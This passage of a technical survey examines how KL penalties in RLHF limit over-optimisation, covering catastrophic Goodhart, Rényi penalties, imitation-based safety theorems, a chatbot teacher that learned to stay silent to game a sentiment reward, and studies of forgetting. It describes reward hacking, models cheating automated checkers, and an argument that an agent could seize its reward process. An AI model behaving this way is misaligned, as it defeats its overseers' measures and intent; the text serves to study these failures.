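All of this reward may be useless. A second theorem in the paper shows that if true utility is light-tailed, its average can rise only by an amount that vanishes as the KL goes to zero. When errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are models with arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL, and an average utility no better than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. By "catastrophic" they mean only that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. The example is more worrying for rare harms, because if the texts that score above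 one million happen to be dangerous, the fine-tuned model writes them ten million times as often, and the average utility over all texts may hardly change.

Other ways of optimising can also fail to improve utility. Kwa and colleagues analyse a system that picks at random among outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the chosen outputs falls back to the base level as the threshold rises. A limit on the density ratio still bounds the harm in that case, but it cannot make the selection improve utility.

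### When errors are light-tailed and independent

The paper also proves a positive result. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal model's average utility grows without bound as the developer weakens the KL penalty.

This result depends on V and X being independent. The optimal model multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Under independence, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of utility, so the model favours high utility exactly as if the reward had no errors. Some of the KL divergence still goes into raising the error instead of utility. If utility and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal model at a KL divergence of 4 nats has an average proxy reward 4 higher and an average utility 2 higher than the original model.

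Light-tailed errors are not enough if they depend on utility. In a counterexample from the paper, utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers correctly if their utility is below −1 or above 1, but adds errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the mediocre answers in between. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large errors, because these are more common than excellent answers. As the selection becomes stricter, average utility settles at 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the better mediocre answers need smaller errors to reach the threshold, which pushes the average up to 1. The errors average zero at every level of utility, so even an unbiased reward model can have this problem.

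### Tests of real reward models

To find out which theorem applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama text looked approximately like bell curves. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but they give this result less weight because nobody uses a random-token generator as a base model.

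Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched adversarially for token sequences that Starling scores highly, but they found none that gave a high reward at low KL divergence. The best sequence was so improbable under the chat model that producing it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. Selecting high-scoring ordinary answers raises the reward far more at the same KL divergence.

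These tests are evidence against very heavy tails in the range they reached. But the region that matters in the worked example has a probability of 10⁻¹², and 16,000 samples provide almost no direct evidence about events rarer than one in several thousand. Extrapolating from the visible part of a tail is also unreliable. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared the toxicity scores of a language model's output with and without added noise. The estimated tail index, which measures how heavy a tail is, differed by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts but by only 0.009 with 30,000. Scores confined between 0 and 1 also falsely looked heavy-tailed until Zhou converted them to log-odds. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates stayed stable when the cut-off for the tail changed.

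Tails may also differ between prompts, which a pooled sample can hide. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated them separately for 500 prompts and found wide variation. However, it measures how densely answers cluster near the maximum of a bounded score, so what it calls a "heavy tail" is not the kind the theorem requires.

Stronger searches have since found much larger errors. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find nonsense that a top-ranked reward model scored at 33.6 or 43.8 on average, depending on the variant, versus 17.5 for GPT-5's reference answers. They used no KL penalty, so the result shows that large errors exist, but not that a model could exploit them while staying close to the base model. If a base model would almost never write such gibberish, a model that often did would have a large KL divergence from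 it.

### Why RLHF works anyway

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF succeeds with imperfect rewards. The penalty protects utility if errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, but then more optimisation should keep increasing utility, whereas Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are dependent, so answers that trigger the reward model's faults also tend to be bad. They do not rule out that a better search would find heavy-tailed errors in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models had such errors when the open ones did not.

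Two things limit how far the negative theorem applies to actual training. A model with a finite context window can write only finitely many texts, so its reward always has a maximum, and the tail can be heavy only up to that point. Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Capping is harmless if extreme scores are mostly errors, but it can introduce new errors if extreme outcomes matter. For example, an agent that trades shares would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both received the lowest possible score.

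The theorem also proves only that bad models with a low KL exist, and training may not find them. Reinforcement learning reinforces text the model samples during training, and a text with a probability of 10⁻¹² will almost certainly not appear in a million samples. Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary KL-penalised training would more likely raise both the reward and the KL, which might still increase utility.

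They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They consider a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how large an error it exploits. Exploiting larger errors raises the KL, so to stay at the target the model must either exploit errors less often or give up quality. Once exploitation earns most of the reward, giving up quality loses less reward than exploiting errors less often. The argument is informal, but it concerns a method that developers have used.

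### Penalties on large density ratios

In all three rows of the earlier table the KL is small but the density ratio is huge, so a penalty that responds more strongly to large ratios should help. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak even when the true reward is bounded, because it lets the model drift towards answers that the human comparisons barely cover. They replace it with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the density ratio averaged over the fine-tuned model's answers, minus one. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the trained model's true reward is nearly as high as that of any model whose answers the data cover well, and never much lower than the base model's. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the logistic formula used in the reward-model loss described earlier.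 Like the earlier bounds on average reward, this guarantee is too coarse to rule out rare harms.

A different team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, addressed heavy tails directly with the Rényi divergence. For an order α greater than 1, it is

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = ln E[ (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))^(α−1) ] / (α − 1), with y drawn from π

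As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence, and as α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Best-of-n and quantilizers limit this ratio. The optimal model also depends on which divergence is limited. With a KL limit, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. A Rényi limit of order 2 makes the probability grow only in proportion to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold get zero probability.

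Their theorem bounds how far the average proxy reward can rise above the base model's:

rise ≤ C · ( 2^(1/θ) · [D_α + c]^(1/θ) + 2 )

C measures the scale of the reward, θ describes its tail, and c is a constant that depends on α and θ. The theorem requires an order above 1, a divergence limit that holds for every prompt, not just on average, and a sub-Weibull reward. A reward is sub-Weibull if the probability of a deviation larger than t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/k)^θ), for some positive k and θ. With θ below 1, this condition allows many heavy-tailed rewards, but it excludes power laws such as the 1/t² example.

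For that example, Hölder's inequality bounds the mean reward if the divergence is limited at any order above 2. If the order-3 divergence is at most 1 nat, the mean reward can rise from 2 to at most 4.9. The order-3 divergence grows as the exploited rewards become more extreme. It is 6.9, 10.4 and 13.8 nats for the changes in the table, even though their KL falls from 0.082 nats to almost nothing.

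The theorem rules out unlimited inflation of the proxy reward, but the bound is loose. With α = 2 and θ = 1/2, it allows a rise of at least 8.9 times C even if the two models are identical. It also bounds only the proxy reward, so a model can satisfy it and still lose true utility. A Rényi limit restricts rare harms better than a KL limit does, but still lets them become much more likely. At order 2, a limit of 0.1 nats keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million event below 325 in a million, while a KL limit of the same size allows about 12,000 in a million.

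Zhang and colleagues tested the Rényi penalty on a small Qwen model. Since open reward models usually look light-tailed, they made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. A stronger reward model, not used in training, provided the gold score. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. The contrast was similar when they trained a model to attack a reward model with gibberish. But they used the same penalty coefficient for every order, and at these orders the Rényi divergence between two models is never smaller than the KL. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which a developer could also get by raising the KL coefficient.

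A developer who relies on a Rényi limit must also show that the trained model stays within it, and doing this by sampling is as hard as confirming a tiny KL. In the middle row of the table, nearly all of the order-2 divergence of 4.6 nats comes from texts that the fine-tuned model writes only once in 100,000 answers.

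## A chatbot trained to please its student: closeness to an imperfect imitation of people

A limit on divergence from the base model is useful only to the extent that the base model can be trusted. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text that people wrote, so a developer may trust the base model because it behaves like people. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved that a fine-tuned model can stay close to such an imitation without staying close to people, even if the imitator reasons ideally from its data. They also trained a chatbot with a divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and it drifted into behaviour few people would show.

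### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Let τ be the trusted policy (people), β the base model and π the fine-tuned model. Imitation training makes KL(τ ‖ β) small, and the penalty in fine-tuning makes KL(π ‖ β) small. A safety argument based on human behaviour requires KL(π ‖ τ) to be small. But KL is not a true distance and does not obey the triangle inequality, so KL(π ‖ τ) can exceed the sum of the other two.

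KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the base model takes a certain action once in 1,000 times, people never take it, and the model otherwise matches people. The KL of people from the base model is 0.001 nats. A fine-tuned model identical to the base has a KL of zero from it, but an infinite KL from people, because it sometimes takes the action that people never take. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the fine-tuned model's KL from people can be infinite however small the other two divergences are.

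The problem remains if people take the action very rarely instead of never. Suppose people take it one time in a billion, the base model takes it one time in 1,000, and fine-tuning raises the model's rate to 2%. The fine-tuned model then has a KL divergence of 0.04 nats from the base model and 0.32 nats from people, but it takes the action 20 million times as often as people do.

The gap arises because KL divergence is asymmetric. Imitation training barely penalises a model for giving a small probability to something people never do, and fine-tuning can then amplify that error. Unlike KL limits, a density-ratio limit between the fine-tuned model and the base model can be combined with one between the base model and people, but imitation training doesn't provide the second limit.

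### Repeated rounds of fine-tuning

The same gap appears when a developer fine-tunes a model, adopts the result as the new base and fine-tunes again. This table shows the worst case for an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the original model, if each round is allowed 0.1 nats.

| Round | Highest possible chance of the event | KL from the previous model | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
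| 1 | 1.2% | 0.1 nats | 0.1 nats |
| 2 | 8.7% | 0.1 nats | 0.9 nats |
| 3 | 24% | 0.1 nats | 2.7 nats |
| 4 | 44% | 0.1 nats | 5.4 nats |

After four rounds the individual figures add up to 0.4 nats, less than a tenth of the actual divergence from the original.

Some developers replace the reference model during training. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a small reasoning model in eight successive runs. The team several times replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, because the KL term had begun to dominate the training loss and updates were shrinking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar replacement every 400 steps in one run with a 32-billion-parameter model. After each reset, the penalty starts again from zero, and the logged KL no longer measures divergence from the original model.

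Resetting the reference model has advantages. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that a penalty towards the original base preserves only behaviours that the base already had, so it does not protect skills that the model learned later. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resets steered training towards answers that the reward model scored more accurately. However, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compared several ways of starting each round and found that KL compounded when a round began from the previous round's model. Returning to the original checkpoint each time, with all the preference data pooled, consistently reduced over-optimisation but limited how far the model could improve. A developer who resets the reference and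 still wants to argue from closeness has to measure the final model against the original one.

### What an ideal imitator cannot rule out

The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues concerns a Bayesian imitator, because the infinite divergence might otherwise be blamed on a careless one. The Bayesian imitator treats many programs as competing hypotheses about how people choose their actions. Each program has a weight, which rises when the program predicts people's actions well and falls when it predicts them badly. The imitator's own prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

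The paper uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of this method that includes every computable hypothesis. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

Now suppose that an event E happens for the first time, in training or in use. The proof shows that a reward-seeking policy can then abandon human behaviour at a limited cost:

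1. Write a program that searches for actions with nearly the highest achievable reward. Call the policy it finds π\*.
2. Modify every program in the imitator's collection so that it behaves as before until E happens and then follows π\*. This takes at most Δ extra bits, where Δ is the complexity of the reward function, plus that of E, plus that of a number that sets the target reward, plus a constant for the search code.
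3. Each modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Since E has never happened before, the two programs have made identical predictions, and the data cannot have changed the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the modified programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict π\*. The imitator therefore gives every future sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π\* gives it.

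The KL of π\* from the imitator is therefore at most Δ · ln 2 nats. (The paper divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is still true.) This bound covers the rest of the agent's existence, however long that is. Before E happens, the agent can copy the imitator exactly, which adds no KL, and save its whole KL budget for the switch.

The bound does not depend on how people actually behave. Even if the imitator was trained only on people who would never follow π\*, it has no data on what they do after E, so it cannot rule out that they would follow π\* then. The stricter penalties from the last section would not help much either, because the fourth step limits the density ratio of every sequence to 2^Δ, so the Rényi divergence of any order is also at most Δ · ln 2. The problem is that the base distribution gives too much probability to behaviour that people would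 not show.

The theorem proves only that a policy can earn nearly maximal reward with a small KL divergence from the imitation of people. The conclusion that such a policy is dangerous also requires that nearly maximal reward be a bad sign. Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work for this premise, including an argument that an agent could best secure its reward permanently by taking control of the process that issues it. If the reward accurately measured what the designers want, the theorem would be reassuring, because a policy could achieve nearly all of it while staying close to the imitation.

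The theorem's relevance also depends on the size of Δ. A budget of 20 nats is less than 29 bits, while 100 characters of ordinary program code take up 800 bits, or about 555 nats. The theorem is therefore of little relevance to a short answer with a budget of 20 nats. It is more relevant to agents that run for a long time, because at 0.01 nats per token an agent accumulates 555 nats in about 55,500 tokens.

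No real language model performs Solomonoff induction, which would need unlimited computation. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of very careful and open-minded reasoning, and argue that its failure should worry developers whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. Their argument is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the theorem applies to neural networks. A network might give far less or far more weight to a sudden change in human behaviour than the ideal imitator does, and nobody has a bound for either case.

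### Why more data barely helps

The amount of human data does not appear in the bound either. More data helps only indirectly. An event that has already happened can no longer serve as E, so the agent has to wait for a new one, which may take more bits to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows very slowly. Reaching a new step number is an event that has never happened before, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, such as 10 to the power of 100. However long the record is, step numbers with short descriptions still lie ahead. The complexity of the simplest event still to come therefore grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, and eventually falls below even the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time.

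The proof allows the event to occur arbitrarily far in the future, perhaps after the agent has been switched off. The paper claims that, in practice, simple new events also occur within an agent's lifetime. Its analogy is self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

A pure imitator is much less worrying than an agent that seeks reward while staying close to one. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that a system trained only to imitate people would very likely not take over the world, because no person ever has and trying would make it a very poor imitation. They reject the idea that it would conclude that people act optimally, since the data contain plenty of evidence against this. Their argument is compatible with the theorem, because if the imitator gives π\* a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, nobody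 will ever see it by sampling from the imitator, but a reward-seeking agent can make it the usual behaviour with a KL divergence of only 555 nats from the imitator.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real network, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without instruction training, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base model. After each student reply, a small classifier rated the reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The reward is a plausible proxy for good teaching, since good teachers probably have happier students, but nobody would want a teacher to maximise it.

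The team first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore designed the network so that it could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and raised the budget gradually during training. They ran three experiments with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned to get much less reward.

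The agents learned to leave the teacher's lines empty. Mixtral then tends to leave the student's line empty as well, and the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. The first few empty lines used much of the agents' budget, but later ones used almost none, because Mixtral predicted that a conversation with several empty lines would continue in the same way. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the 256 tokens and again used budget mainly when it first made the change. The 10-nat budget was too small for that switch, and the agent left its lines empty less reliably.

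The team then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the more heavily optimised agent won, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

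More optimisation made the teacher worse and simpler, which fits the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured. The harm was mild, since the teacher's silence was rude but not dangerous.

Cohen and colleagues also infer that the agent had moved further from people than from Mixtral. An agent that almost always does something people do in fewer than one conversation in 22,000 has a KL divergence from people of more than 10 nats. They reasonably guess, without having counted, that fewer than one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you".

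The experiment supports the part of the theory about imitators, because the agent could stay close to the base model while exploiting simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It does not test whether nearly optimal policies are simple in general, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward and the agent did no long-range planning. The result also comes from only one base model and one game. Mixtral may have predicted continued silence because language models tend to repeat patterns in their context, and not because it weighs hypotheses by Bayesian inference. The switch adds the same KL divergence under either explanation, so the warning about KL budgets still applies.

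### Total KL as a safety measure

The silent teacher shows that a lower average KL per token doesn't necessarily make an agent behave more like the base model. Cohen and colleagues trained their agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, which halved the average per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20 nats. Once an agent has used the part of the budget needed to switch to empty replies, it can keep giving them for the rest of a longer conversation.

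Developers' training code encourages the per-token view. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that implementations often apply the KL penalty at each token, although the reward usually arrives only at the end of the answer. The average in a training log can then be small and steady while a few tokens account for most of the divergence.

Total KL can be large for the long outputs of reasoning models. At VibeThinker's highest logged rate, about 0.0019 nats per token, a model would accumulate 20 nats in about 10,500 tokens and 62 nats in 32,768 tokens, the maximum output length in the *DeepSeek-R1* run with the moving reference. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to think in terms of total KL. For an agent that keeps a memory or works on one task for days, the relevant total covers the whole task rather than a single reply.

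Even the total divergence can be the same for many harmless changes and one harmful switch, so a developer also has to look at where in the text the divergence occurs and what the model does afterwards.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit and replacing the imitator. Their candidate is the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It first selects the hypotheses about people that are still plausible. A hypothesis counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all others that are at least as likely. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the selected hypotheses gives it. If the hypotheses give different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person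 what to do.

Suppose two hypotheses about the teacher remain plausible. Under one, the teacher answers with probability 0.9 and stays silent with probability 0.1, and under the other, the teacher always answers. The pessimistic imitator answers with probability 0.9, asks for help with probability 0.1 and never stays silent. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two hypotheses and give silence some probability, which fine-tuning could amplify.

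The guarantee follows in one line. As long as the true description of people is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do. Dividing by a smaller probability can only raise the log-ratio, so

KL(π ‖ people) ≤ KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator)

This makes up for the lack of a triangle inequality, because a policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of people. Such a policy gives zero probability to anything that people never do. The guarantee is weaker for things that people do very rarely, since the earlier ceilings for rare events still apply.

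The guarantee holds only if the true description of people is among the hypotheses from the start and α is smaller than that description's initial weight multiplied by the risk of failure the designer accepts. Nobody knows that weight. If α is too large, the true description may drop out and the guarantee no longer holds. A very small α makes more hypotheses count as plausible, so the system asks for help more often.

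Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the requests become rarer with time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the sum of θ³ over all future steps has an expected value of at most

A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of possible actions and w the initial weight of the true description. They illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million hypotheses and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this example. The method worked far better than the proof guarantees, but in a world with only three clients.

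Real people are much harder to describe. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing the 2021 paper, one commenter constructs a case in which each wrong hypothesis errs at a different moment. The imitator must then ask for help about as many times as there are hypotheses, so the number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w, and the commenter suspects that w is below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a real person. The post's author concedes that the number of requests can't depend on w any more favorably than this in general, and that the proved bound is worse, but considers the case unrealistic because ordinary observations should quickly eliminate most wrong hypotheses. The number of requests would then depend on how much weight remains on hypotheses that behave well until a critical moment, and the two did not agree on how much that is. The commenter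 also asks whether waiting for help is always safe, since many systems might stop at the same time.

No one can yet build the pessimistic imitator for language. It would have to find every program that plausibly describes human behaviour and take the minimum over them, while ordinary training produces a single network. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models might be a step towards it. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. If every network makes the same mistake about people, the minimum will contain that mistake too, and the system will not ask for help.

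## RL's Razor: measured evidence that low KL preserves earlier behaviour

In experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned models with a smaller KL from their base generally kept more of what the base had learned. This is not guaranteed, because in theory a model with a small KL can still behave very differently from its base.

### Forgetting and KL on the new task

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at older ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cause. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated example answers, mostly written by stronger models. For reinforcement learning, they mainly used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above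 the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty.

RL's Razor used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and to train a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. It then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. It ran each method dozens of times with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between accuracy on the new task and scores on the older ones. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the older tasks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

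To find out what determines forgetting, the team needed far more runs than large models allow, so they used a small image classifier. It first learned to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits with any digit of the same parity, so a 4 could correctly be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. With about 500 runs per method, they used R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, to check how well different measures of how much the model had changed predicted the forgetting.

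| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL of the base model from the fine-tuned model | 0.96 |
| KL of the fine-tuned model from the base model | 0.93 |
| Total variation between their outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, best of two measures | 0.55 |

All the output measures used only digit images from the new task, so divergence on the new task predicted damage to the old one. The best predictor averages over the base model's answers. The divergence used in a KL penalty, which averages over the fine-tuned model's answers, predicted the damage almost as well.

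Two further tests suggest that the learned distribution matters more than the training method. Supervised fine-tuning on digit labels chosen to keep the KL as low as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A model trained to imitate the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning had the same trade-off as its teacher.

For the language models, KL predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. Larger model size did not prevent forgetting, since models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost old abilities as they gained new ones from supervised fine-tuning on chemistry.

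### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways. The model trains on its own current outputs (on-policy training), and it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A method that reinforced only the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from right and wrong answers written by other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Training on its own outputs, rather than learning from wrong answers, therefore kept the model close to its base.

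The theory starts from an identity. Let s be the probability that the base model π₀ succeeds at a task. For any model q that always succeeds,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀ given success) + ln(1/s)

The first term is zero only if q keeps the base model's correct answers in their original proportions. That q is therefore the closest perfect model, and we can sample from it by drawing from the base model and discarding incorrect answers. If the base model succeeds 20% of the time, the closest perfect model has a KL of ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. A model that always gives one correct answer, which the base model gives once in 1,000 attempts, has a KL of about 6.9 nats.

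Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the model closest to the starting model in KL divergence, among the models the network can represent that always pass. If the network can represent every distribution, no answer in this limit is more than 1/s times as likely as it was at the start, where s is the starting model's success rate. This is a density-ratio bound like a quantilizer's. With a 20% success rate, a one-in-a-million answer could rise to at most five in a million.

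That protection weakens on hard tasks. Suppose the base model solves a programming problem honestly once in 10,000 attempts and fools the automatic checker equally often. A model that always passes must have a KL of at least 8.5 nats from the base model, and the one that reaches this minimum cheats half the time. Honest solutions and cheating are both 5,000 times as likely as they were in the base model.

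The proof also depends on conditions that real training doesn't meet. RL's Razor acknowledges that neural networks don't generally form the kind of model family it assumes. Each update must also be close to an exact projection onto that family, which a single gradient step is not. In the simplest case, with one adjustable score per answer, an average gradient step raises each correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability. Common correct answers then become more likely relative to rare ones, so training ends further from the base model than the theorem predicts.

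The theorem and the forgetting result also use opposite directions of KL. The theorem is about minimising the KL of the fine-tuned model from the base, which was the second-best predictor of forgetting. The forgetting result uses the KL of the base from the fine-tuned model, which is infinite for any perfect model if the base sometimes fails. The theory helps explain why reinforcement learning makes conservative changes, but not why those changes preserve old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain this preservation and do not know whether the pattern holds in frontier-scale models.

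### A few tokens change a great deal

KL can be low even when a model has changed very unevenly. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared next-token probabilities in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The team had the trained models solve competition mathematics problems, then computed the probabilities from before and after training at every position in the answers. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

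More than 83% of positions showed almost no divergence after training with DAPO, a method without a KL penalty. The share was above 98% for a second model trained under tighter constraints. The larger changes tended to occur near the beginning of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, and to a lesser extent near the end. DAPO sometimes overturned confident base-model predictions. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

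The few changed tokens accounted for the improvement in accuracy. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices during generation gradually raised accuracy to the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers brought accuracy back down.

Averaging KL over tokens hides this pattern. Suppose that fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 90% at one position in a 1,000-token answer and leaves every other position alone. The KL at that position is about 5.9 nats, but the average is only 0.006 nats per token. A slight change in style throughout the answer could produce the same average, for example if every position had a choice between two tokens and the probability of the first rose from 50% to about 55%. The silent teacher's switch to empty lines was a concentrated change,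 like the first example, and the Qwen results suggest that such concentration is normal in reinforcement learning.

The sparsity figures give little information about rare tokens. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in 1,000, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. The main analysis also drops unlikely tokens before comparing the models, although the team found similar sparsity using estimates of the full distributions. A position that looks unchanged may therefore have become much more dangerous in rare cases.

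### Training a model to withstand later fine-tuning

The language-model benchmarks in *RL's Razor* did not test whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model to handle harmful requests safely, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. Rewards for safety and helpfulness both fell as the per-token KL from the safety-trained model grew, though larger models lost less. At about 0.3 nats per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed.

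In this experiment the safety-trained model was the base for the later fine-tuning. The team's method, FRPO (fine-tuning robust policy optimisation), tries to make that base harder to damage. Ordinary training maximises the model's own average reward. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward among all models within a KL of ρ from it, so it prepares for the worst fine-tuning that the limit allows. For a reward r, this leads to the objective

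−λ · ln E[ exp(−r/λ) ]

averaged over prompts, with a penalty for divergence from the model before safety training. A smaller λ gives low-reward answers more weight, while a very large λ gives back ordinary GRPO. When ρ is small, the worst-case average is approximately the mean reward minus √(2ρ) times its standard deviation. A model that is usually very safe but occasionally very unsafe therefore does worse under FRPO than a consistent model with the same average.

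After fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics, models trained with FRPO at λ = 0.2 kept more of their safety than GRPO-trained models and learned the new task about as well. On the mathematics test, the score of FRPO-trained Mistral rose from 48.7% to 56.2%, while that of GRPO-trained Mistral rose from 48.4% to 55.5%.

FRPO also preserved more mathematical ability than GRPO. After training on competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 73.0% on the MATH500 benchmark with either method. The team then fine-tuned both versions on 25,000 programming examples. The MATH500 score fell to 42.3% for the GRPO version and to 64.5% for the best FRPO version, which used λ = 2. Their programming scores were almost equal, at 62.5% and 62.4%.

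The experiments support FRPO better than its formula does. In the formula, ρ is the total KL over an answer, but Sabbaghi and colleagues chose λ using per-token values between 0.02 and 0.3. At 0.3 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a total KL of 30 nats, 100 times the value they put into the formula. The KL limit is also an average over prompts, so even the exact version protects average reward and not the model's behaviour on any particular prompt.

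### A regularity and a bound

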